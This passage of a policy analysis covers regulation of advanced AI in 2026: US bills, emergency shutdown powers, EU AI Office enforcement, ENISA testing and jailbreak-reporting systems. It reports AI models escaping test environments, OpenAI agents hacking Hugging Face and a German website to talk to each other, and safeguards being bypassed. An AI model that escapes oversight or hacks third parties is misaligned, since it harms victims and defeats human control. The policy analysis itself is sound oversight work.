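The exclusion probably changes little for Chinese models, since a Chinese company is unlikely to volunteer its model to the US government a month before launch. It is harder to defend for American models. A developer can't add safeguards to weights that people have already downloaded, so the weeks before publication are the only time a review could prevent harm.

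Developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Companies trying to catch up avoid a possible month-long delay. But Nolan also reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Some firms that work with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

An authority still has options once a model's weights are public, starting with running its own tests. Testers can remove the safeguards, as an attacker would, and measure what the model can still do. The results stay valid for the downloaded file because it doesn't change, whereas a provider can update a hosted model without renaming it. However, other people will train modified copies and connect them to better tools, and some of those copies will be more dangerous than the original.

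The urgency depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. Nolan describes the Chinese releases as "uncomfortably close to the American frontier". In June, Anthropic found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the flaws and the exploit in Amazon's report on Fable 5. In early August, Coleman wrote that a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3, had reportedly escaped its testing environment. An escape is weak evidence of hacking skill unless one knows how secure the environment was. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*, however, argues that Washington's alarm about recent Chinese progress may be unwarranted.

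An authority that wants to find out who uses an open-weight model can start with cloud companies. A group attacking thousands of targets at once needs a lot of computing power, and its cloud provider may notice a sudden large order or receive complaints about the traffic. Download counts are much less informative, because one person may download a file once and copy it to a thousand machines, while many others download it and never run it.

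Intelligence agencies may also learn that a person or group they already watch is running a model on its own hardware, for instance by reading messages about the tools it uses. This works best against known foreign groups and hardly at all against newcomers.

The remaining option is to help defenders before such a model arrives. Suppose a closed model can first exploit a class of flaws in January, and an open-weight model can first do so in September. Defenders with access to the closed model have eight months to find those flaws, and software makers have to write patches and get customers to install them in the same period. If patching and installation usually take three months, any flaw found after early June may still be open when everyone can download the open-weight model.

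Open-weight models are also useful to defenders. Hugging Face used one to investigate the July attack. A ban would have taken that tool away without affecting copies already on people's machines.

### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23, two weeks before the White House meeting, three Republicans and three Democrats in the House introduced their own plan, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the work. Trahan released a revised version in November without him as a formal sponsor, though she has said they are still talking.

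The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows how the system would work in practice. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and supervise private organisations that check the developers. A developer's duties would depend on its size, which the bill measures over the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main outside check |
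|---|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit of whether it follows its own published safety framework |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same audit, and an assessment of whether its safety measures are adequate |

A company counts as "large" only if it passes both thresholds. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the Republican sponsors, arguing that only a handful of companies need this kind of oversight. But revenue is a poor guide to how well a model can hack. A startup that had spent $3 billion on development and sold almost nothing would not be "large", even if its first model matched Mythos 5.

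The bill also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, the same threshold as in California. As training methods improve, developers need fewer calculations to reach the same ability, so a fixed threshold would miss a growing number of dangerous models. The bill directs the Under Secretary to consider these efficiency gains, which would only justify lowering the threshold, but the Under Secretary could only raise it.

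Independent verification organisations would assess very large developers. To apply for a licence, an organisation would submit a plan that sets out its tests and how it would make a developer correct a deficiency. It would also have to show that it is independent of the AI industry. If a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, the Under Secretary would have to revoke the organisation's licence. The only exception would be if the organisation had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make, which gives it a good reason to put problems in writing.

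"Adequate" has an unusual definition here. The expected benefits of a model must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. Suppose a model saves defenders $1 billion a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone uses it in an attack that costs $20 billion. The expected loss is

0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

so the model passes. If the chance is 10%, the expected loss is $2 billion and it fails. The standard works only as well as the estimate of that chance, and nobody has much data on attacks that haven't happened yet. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree by a factor of ten. Records of misuse after release would improve the estimate, which is a good reason to give verifiers access to them.

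The bill's definition of a "substantial modification" is among the most important for monitoring after release. It means a significant change in how a model is deployed that calls for a new risk assessment, such as adding features, letting customers fine-tune the model or releasing its weights. An American company that started with a hosted model and later published it would therefore have to reassess the risk, a case the White House framework does not cover. Weakening a safeguard might also qualify. Fable 5.1's more permissive rules on looking for vulnerabilities are a likely candidate, but the Under Secretary would have to write the criteria.

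The definition of a "critical safety incident" is broader than in California and New York. Those states count a theft of weights or a loss of control only if it leads to death or injury. The FRONTIER Act's July text drops that condition. It also adds cyber weapons to the kinds of weapon that a model must not help people build, with no requirement that the model act alone. Some familiar examples show the difference:

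| Event | California | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Not an incident | An incident |
| OpenAI's models get out of a test and hack Hugging Face | Not an incident, according to state officials | Probably an incident, as a loss of control |
| A thief uses a customer's account to shut down a hospital for four days, at a cost of $80 million | Probably not an incident | Probably not an incident |
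| The same, but 60 patients die | Disputable, because the thief directed the model | Probably an incident, if the model gave help with a cyber weapon that was not publicly available |

The bill does not define "loss of control", and a developer could argue that it never lost control of a model it was able to switch off. That argument would matter for Anthropic's summer cases, in which the models used an internet connection that the test setup had wrongly left open. OpenAI's agents are a clearer example of loss of control. Irwin cites a Reuters report that some of them had hacked a German website in May and turned it into a message board for each other. OpenAI officials had known about the hack for weeks before Reuters published the story in September. Under a broad definition of an incident, they would have had to tell the government even if they preferred not to tell the public.

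The omission in the third row is more serious, because developers' threat-intelligence teams find that kind of misuse most often. Under the July text, as under state law, the government would probably learn about most of it only if the developer chose to share it.

### MONITOR and SAFE AI

Two stronger proposals appeared in the first week of December. Targeted News Service, which distributes official press releases, dates the discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act to December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to a release from his office carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues compare both with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in who does the checking and what a developer needs before release:

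| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a release requires | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Compliance with safety standards that the government sets |

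The MONITOR Act resembles drug approval, in which a product stays off the market until a regulator agrees. That gives officials the most influence before launch, when the developer wants their approval. Officials can't anticipate every problem, as the quick bypass of Fable 5's well-tested safeguards showed, so a licensing system would still need people to monitor the model after release.

The SAFE AI Act is better suited to that because of its resident evaluators, who would test models before a company used them internally as well as before it sold them. They would have known about OpenAI's research prototype. American bank regulators have long placed examiners inside the largest banks for similar reasons. Someone who works in the building can notice that a team has stopped investigating certain alarms, or ask to see a log the same afternoon, while an outside office has to know the log exists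 before requesting it.

This depends on what the evaluators may read and on whether the government can find enough of them. AI companies pay far more than the civil service, and CAISI was already losing senior officials to the White House in the autumn. Evaluators who spend years inside one company may also come to see its problems the way its staff do. Rotating them between companies would reduce that risk, but they would need time to learn each new company's systems.

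In September, Schiff called truly independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard, and said that a law should require every company to have them (Schiff 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill relies on independent organisations for verification, while the SAFE AI Act uses government staff.

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. If the final wording is strict enough, Hugging Face could have sought damages from OpenAI under it without showing that a particular employee was careless. The Act would probably help the hospital in the stolen-account example less, because the model did what the thief told it to do, and its actions were unintended only by the developer.

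Another provision would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues conclude that this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The link to hacking is indirect, but a slower pace would give defenders more time between model generations.

The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), also promises incident reporting and civil penalties. Most of the act would take effect 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027 and the president signed it at once, the main duties would begin in July 2028. For comparison, 18 months before January 2027 was the summer of 2025, most of a year before Mythos Preview appeared. The FRONTIER Act's July text was somewhat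 faster, giving the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules and large developers a year to publish their safety frameworks and arrange their first audits.

### When the government could stop a model

Under the one exception to the SAFE AI Act's delay, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately after the act became law. Jacobs describes this as targeted authority for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", and her office promises due process for developers.

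The July version of the FRONTIER Act also included a power of suspension. According to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients, this power covered both developing and deploying a model. The bill defines deployment as making a model available for others to use, so a suspension could apply to a model already on sale as well as one awaiting launch.

Support for some power to stop a model goes beyond these sponsors. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined such a power with a duty of care for AI companies. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supported a "kill switch" for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). The disagreement is mostly about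 how much danger should be required before a model can be stopped.

In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Anthropic confirmed the draft and called its contents "sensible policies" that it had advocated since June.

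The June shutdown would probably have failed this test. Weaker public models could reproduce the results of Amazon's bypass, so those results fell far short of showing that a billion-dollar attack was imminent. Officials could have cited their suspicions of foreign access to Mythos, but they would have needed evidence of what the foreigners were about to do with it.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He thinks Anthropic's business interests motivated the draft. Anthropic does have an obvious interest in avoiding a repeat of what happened in June, but so does any company whose customers depend on one model. A published threshold would also protect smaller developers, who have less to offer in a negotiation.

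The bigger weakness in Anthropic's draft is that the government could learn of a danger late. Independent evaluators, whom the developer may pay as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result, would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. An evaluator who saw the danger on the second day of a three-week assessment could therefore wait until three days after it ended to report it. Evaluators would also examine a model only periodically, and a serious jailbreak could appear between assessments.

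"Imminent" is also hard to apply to a new jailbreak, which may make a large attack much more likely without anyone knowing who will carry it out or when. Under a strict reading, officials would have to wait until they had identified a particular attacker, and withdrawing the model might then be too late. A looser reading would bring back the uncertainty that Anthropic wants to remove.

Due process need not delay an emergency order. Officials could suspend a model first, then give the developer written reasons and a hearing within a few days. In June, a hearing a week after the order would not have kept Fable 5 online, but it would have required Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to show his evidence to somebody outside the administration well before the 18 days were up.

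### Who should be in charge

The White House prefers voluntary cooperation led by its national security officials. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, and Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, oversees the Super Intelligence Force. Their agencies know what foreign hackers are doing and can discuss it with a developer in secret. A voluntary arrangement is also quick to set up. The administration had its arrangement in place two months after the executive order, while Congress was still revising its bills in December.

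Trahan said in August that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Part of her argument is about accountability, since intelligence agencies can withhold most of what they do from the public. The agencies' own use of the models also strengthens the case for a civilian regulator, because an agency that helps decide who gets a model should preferably not be competing with the applicants for it. The NSA was already using Mythos Preview when the White House opposed wider access to it in April.

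A civilian regulator under the Commerce Department would not completely solve this, because Commerce imposed the June order and its secretary answers to the president. The FRONTIER Act's July text also excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a government agency used a model in a cyber operation that went wrong, the harm might not count as an incident, however many people it affected.

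Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think-tank, fears that the administration's "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" will be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. He and Trahan would probably disagree about how much regulation AI needs, but both object to decisions that outsiders cannot examine. Companies could at least read their duties in Biden's order, and every regulation under the FRONTIER Act's July text would go through the usual public notice and comment.

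Developers' internal use of models is also disputed. In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The White House framework may not give officials any reason to look at such use before a company announces a launch.

The sponsors changed their approach to state law between July and December. According to Policy Gradients, the July FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosures for frontier models. Its supporters wanted to avoid having different rules in different states. Anthropic's draft and the September Senate draft would also have overridden some state laws, but none of the three bills under consideration in December would override stronger state laws. That would protect California's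 plans, which *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes as including emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in AI companies. Developers may have to answer to several regulators about the same model, but a state could act if the federal government did not.

None of the three bills is close to becoming law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which should help Trahan and Schiff if they reintroduce theirs. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. In early December, Celeste Maloy of Utah was the only Republican backing any of the three bills.

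## European enforcement powers and the testing of Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, May to December 2026

While Congress was still drafting its bills, the European Union had a law with several of the same powers. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, tell providers to withdraw them, and fine providers that refuse. By early December it had publicly used only the power to demand information. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that autumn with access that the companies had granted voluntarily.

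### What the AI Office can do

Under Article 88 of the AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, and it delegates the work to the AI Office. National authorities can ask the office to investigate a provider. The office can also open an investigation on its own initiative, according to *Recital 162*. Article 89 lets the office monitor whether providers comply with the Act and with any code of practice they have signed.

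The Commission's mildest formal step is to request information under Article 91. It can ask for the documents that providers must keep under the Act, and for anything else it needs to judge whether a provider complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. For a model that can hack, the Commission could ask how the provider detects misuse and what misuse it has found.

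If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The article mentions access to the model through an API (a connection for other software) and to its source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules in force since August 10, lets the Commission ask for much more, including the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have.

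The Commission can also make a provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. This helps in testing hacking abilities because a provider that could read the evaluators' prompts would learn which weaknesses they were looking for and could patch only those. The same rules provide for data sharing by providers in real or near real time, so officials could in principle follow some information continuously instead of waiting for reports.

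Article 93 then lets the Commission request three kinds of measures from a provider:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

A provider can offer commitments instead. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them binding and close the matter. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), by the Harvard researcher Christoph, compares this to EU competition law. The terms on which Fable 5 returned in June look similar, but Anthropic's published promises carried no penalty if broken. The Commission can reopen proceedings against a provider that breaks a binding commitment.

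Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, withholds requested information or gives a misleading answer, denies access for an evaluation, or fails to carry out a requested measure. The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the fixed sum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four offences, although Christoph describes a lower one of 1% for withholding information or access.

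### A reported jailbreak, step by step

Suppose that in February 2027 an independent researcher finds a jailbreak that unlocks most of the hacking abilities of a model on sale in the EU. She tells the developer, which disputes how serious the jailbreak is, so she reports it to the AI Office.

None of the office's three online channels is meant for the researcher. The European Commission's *AI Act Complaint Tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain model providers' main duties. The second, described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), accepts complaints about those duties only from companies that have built an AI system on the model. The third, for whistleblowers, accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. The researcher can still write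 to the office directly, or persuade a company that has built on the model to file a complaint. No rule sets a deadline for the office to reply.

She could also approach a member of the scientific panel, 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office. Article 90 lets the panel send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level. Springflod's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* says a majority of members must agree, which means at least 31 votes if every seat is filled. An alert allows the office to use its powers but does not oblige it to.

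From there, the case could go through these steps, though the office can skip some of them:

| Step | Trigger | Possible outcomes | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | A letter, a complaint, an alert or the office's own monitoring | No action, informal talks or a formal request | None |
| Dialogue with the provider | Doubts about the model or the provider's compliance | A fix, an offer of commitments, or a formal step | None |
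| Request for information (Article 91) | The Commission needs facts to judge compliance | A satisfactory answer, an evaluation, or a fine for a false answer | Set in each request |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Too little information, or a systemic risk to investigate | No concern, a serious concern, or a fine for refusing access | Set in each decision for granting access; none for finishing the evaluation |
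| Corrective measure (Article 93) | A measure is "necessary and appropriate"; risk mitigation also needs an evaluation | A fix, binding commitments, restriction, withdrawal or recall | At least 10 working days for the provider to respond first, except in urgent cases |
| Emergency interim measure | Urgent risk of serious damage, and an apparent breach of the Act | For example, a block on offering the model in the EU | No minimum wait |
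| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent breach | A fine, or a decision to close the case | At least 21 days to answer preliminary findings; five years from the breach to impose the fine |

Most cases would probably end at the second step. According to the law firm WSGR, the AI Office calls "technical compliance dialogues" its preferred first tool. If the developer reproduces the jailbreak, blocks it and shows that nobody else has used it, the office has little reason to take the case further.

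A stubborn developer would be harder to deal with, because a jailbreak is not necessarily a breach of the Act. Providers must assess and reduce systemic risks, and one that tested its model thoroughly and reacted quickly may have met that duty even if the model was dangerous for a week. The Commission can require mitigation without finding a breach, but only after an evaluation. Its emergency power allows it to act within days, but only if it has made at least a preliminary finding of a breach. It therefore has no quick way to require mitigation of a dangerous model if the developer has complied with the Act.

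The Commission could try to fill this gap with its power to request a restriction or recall, which Article 93 allows wherever it is "necessary and appropriate". A provider would probably challenge such a broad reading in court. It might also challenge an emergency order, because the power to issue one comes from the Commission's procedural rules and Articles 88 to 94 do not mention it.

The provider also has more protection than Anthropic had in June. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights found in EU product law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for any order and tell the company how to contest it. If there is no time for a hearing beforehand, the authority must hold one as soon as possible afterwards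 and promptly review the order.

Before the Commission fines a provider, it sends the provider its preliminary findings, and the provider can answer them in up to 50 pages. The provider can also see the documents that the findings cite, and a few named outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions. A request for information restarts the five-year limit for imposing a fine, but the Commission must generally impose it within ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

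### How ENISA gained access

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, European authorities knew very little about it. Politico contacted officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The German agency had not been able to test the model, whereas UK AISI published its test results that month.

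In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new hacking tools and asked for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, to get access. The Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice. In June, Anthropic agreed in principle to give ENISA access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

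ENISA then waited another three months. The American export controls on Mythos 5 probably explain some of the delay in June, but not directly the delay in July and August, although Anthropic kept consulting US officials about who could use its models.

On September 10, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). He added that the agency already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on September 3.

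A fairer comparison with that week is three months, which Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts from the release of Mythos 5 to selected partners. The Next Web gives five months for Mythos because it counts from Anthropic's April announcement of Mythos Preview, an earlier model.

By then Mythos 5 was no longer the newest version. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) and *EU Gets Access to Anthropic Cyber AI* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that ENISA still had no access to Mythos 5.1. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing or which safeguards were on, although UK AISI's two tests of Mythos Preview had shown why these details matter.

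### Voluntary access and Article 92

Article 92 gives the Commission and its AI Office the power to evaluate a model. To use it, the Commission must send the provider a request stating the legal basis and the fines for refusing. The Commission has announced no such request for either model, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic". The Next Web presents ENISA's tests as an early example of regulators using Article 55 to examine models, but that article sets out what providers must do.

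The Commission can require mitigation of a systemic risk only after an Article 92 evaluation, so if ENISA found something alarming, its results alone would not be enough. They would be a very good reason for the AI Office to start its own evaluation, but that takes time. Voluntary access also lets the developer decide which version to provide and for how long.

By October, ENISA also had access to Google's models and was testing a couple of Chinese open-weight ones, its executive director, Juhan Lepassaar, told Politico. The Commission's Joint Research Centre was comparing Chinese, American and European models on its own secure computers. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the centre had not asked the Chinese developers for special access. Safety and security were not the main focus of the centre's study. The two bodies are also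 building a platform, due by the end of 2026, where energy companies, banks and hospitals can try AI tools on mock networks.

### Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office first used its new powers on August 24, when it sent providers a letter titled "Simple request for information", according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Andreas Mätzler. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) dates the requests to September 1 and reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because he analyses the requests themselves. Requests on that scale look more like routine supervision than suspicion of particular companies. Christoph had suggested in May that the office begin this way, to find gaps before they became accepted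 practice.

OpenAI and Anthropic faced more specific questions. The Commission was already talking to both companies in August about their models' cyber incidents, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. In October, Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) links the requests to OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and to the three organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) adds that the office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. It is unclear whether these requests were part of the August batch.

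*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. One reason for doubt is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI's research prototype seems to fit that exception, but GPT-5.6 Sol does not.

That dispute matters more for a fine than for an information request. Both companies sell other general-purpose models in the EU, and the Commission can request whatever information it needs to judge whether they comply. A company that manages its research tests carelessly may be careless with its commercial models too. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing a request or giving misleading answers "is finable on its own".

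On November 16, the AI Office briefed the Act's advisory forum on its enforcement work, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). By early December, the Commission had announced no finding against either company, no Article 92 evaluation, no corrective measure and no fine.

Four months is a short time for a European investigation. The Commission opened its early cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, within months of the main duties taking effect in August 2023, and Christoph notes that none led to a fine in the first year. But AI models change faster than social networks. Anthropic released two newer versions of Mythos 5 within about five months of its launch, so a finding that took a year to reach would probably concern a model that few people still used.

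### How many people work on this

Reported staff numbers for the AI Office differ widely, mainly because they cover different things. In a June reply to the Parliament, Virkkunen said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web reported that the office began enforcement with a team of 36.

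The larger total includes people who do other work, such as promoting innovation. The 36 may be members of the safety unit or a separate group that overlaps with it, so adding the two figures could count some people twice. Probably about 40 people were available to supervise the most advanced models, with some help from colleagues and ENISA.

A unit of 40 people is small for this work. If 30 companies answered the first requests, there would be little more than one person to read each company's documents, even if nobody in the unit did anything else. Pour Demain, a think-tank cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The comparable figure is the unit's 40, not the office's total of 140. UK AISI, which has no enforcement work, has more than 100 technical staff.

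Pay explains part of the difference. The Decoder reports that EU pay scales are rigid, unlike UK AISI's, and that EU hiring was so slow that candidates took other jobs while they waited.

The Commission could get help from outside experts, including those on the scientific panel. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But when the Commission picks an expert for an evaluation, it must consider the expert's contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. The rule is sensible, though it counts against some of the most experienced testers. METR, for example, knows OpenAI's and Anthropic's summer incidents well because the companies brought it in to examine them.

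### Models that Europe cannot buy

Many of these powers depend on a model being on the EU market. Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that Europe had little say over Mythos Preview because Anthropic had not released it there. But official guidelines extend the Act to some models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service offered in the EU or affects people's rights there. The guidelines could cover a model that Anthropic uses to build or run its European products, but are much less likely to cover one that only American power companies use to scan their own networks.

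An order to withdraw a model from the EU would also fail to stop a hacker outside the EU from using it against a European hospital. To prevent such attacks, the Commission would need the developer to change the model everywhere. A developer might do so anyway, because maintaining a separate European version costs money, but it could also stop selling the model in Europe.

American export controls could keep a developer from giving the Commission timely access to a model. If the Commerce Department sent another letter like the one in June, the developer would need an American licence to show the model to European officials. If the Commission then requested access under Article 92, the developer could miss the deadline and risk a fine while waiting for the licence, or face criminal penalties in the US for not waiting. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would probably allow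 more time, but its evaluation would then depend on the US government's consent.

The Commission also faces pressure over trade. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. A broad tariff could cost Europe far more than an AI fine would bring in, so the Commission has a reason to prefer quiet information requests to a public penalty. The EU had also postponed some other duties under the AI Act to help European companies compete, though it left the rules for general-purpose models in force. In November, civil-society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement.

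### Do legal powers speed up access?

The argument that the powers help is that a developer expecting a formal deadline may prefer to agree on its own terms first, whereas it would have little reason to hurry if it could refuse indefinitely. Virkkunen pointed out in June that access would become mandatory in August "where necessary". ENISA got access to Mythos 5 less than six weeks after the powers took effect, and to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release.

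The timing is only weak supporting evidence, because Anthropic had agreed in principle before August. The two cases also involve different companies, and OpenAI was releasing Astra when ENISA got access, whereas Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to approved partners. The British case also shows that an authority can get early access without legal power if developers value its expertise. UK AISI had tested at least 16 models by April, three of them before their public launch.

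Legal powers are probably most useful when a developer has something to hide or sees no benefit in cooperating, and neither was clearly true in these two cases. Mythos 5.1 would have been a better test of those powers, but only American organisations could use it when Anthropic released it, so the Commission might have had trouble showing that the model was on the EU market.

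## Warnings from outside researchers and employees

An authority that tests a model or questions its developer mostly finds the problems it was already looking for. It may hear of other problems from outside researchers or the developer's own staff. By late 2026 these people had several ways to report a concern, but few led directly to an authority.

### A common system for reporting flaws

The software industry has been developing a custom for handling outside warnings for about three decades. A researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker privately, gives it time to write a patch, and then publishes the finding. Researchers often set a deadline, because some makers would otherwise put off the work indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in many companies' products, normally allows 90 days, or seven if attackers are already using the flaw. The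 CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which steps in when a flaw affects many companies or a maker doesn't reply, normally allows 45 days.

In 2025 Shayne Longpre of MIT and his co-authors proposed a similar system for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Researchers would describe flaws in a standard format, and a shared coordinator would pass each report to every company affected by the flaw. Developers would also promise not to take legal action against people who tested their models in good faith. Testers need that promise because trying to jailbreak a model often breaks the developer's terms of use, so a researcher could lose an account or face a claim under anti-hacking law.

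A year later, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found them hard to use. Many AI researchers didn't know that the developers' forms existed. Only three of the 12 accepted anonymous reports. One form had 53 fields and another had seven, so a report written for one was of little use for the other. The survey also found little evidence that developers shared reports with competitors. A researcher whose jailbreak works on four companies' models therefore has to file four reports to inform them all.

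The group tried to fix this with FLARE-AI, an open-source form with six required questions. It can send one report to whichever developers, security agencies and incident databases the researcher chooses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies that advised on the design. The form does not prepare reports for regulators such as the EU's AI Office, though some recipients may forward reports to them. There is also little evidence so far that the form works. Security researchers tried prototypes on flaws they had already found, which helped the designers remove confusing questions but could not show whether the form would lead developers to fix more flaws.

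### What happens to a jailbreak report

Several developers pay outsiders for finding flaws. In a week-long Anthropic challenge in February 2025, 339 researchers held more than 300,000 conversations with a demonstration model, according to *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* by HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. Four teams earned a total of $55,000, or about 18 cents per conversation.

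That challenge concerned chemical, biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's continuing programme is narrower still and pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Participants get free access to a test version of the company's latest model but must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* bars them from publishing a jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it.

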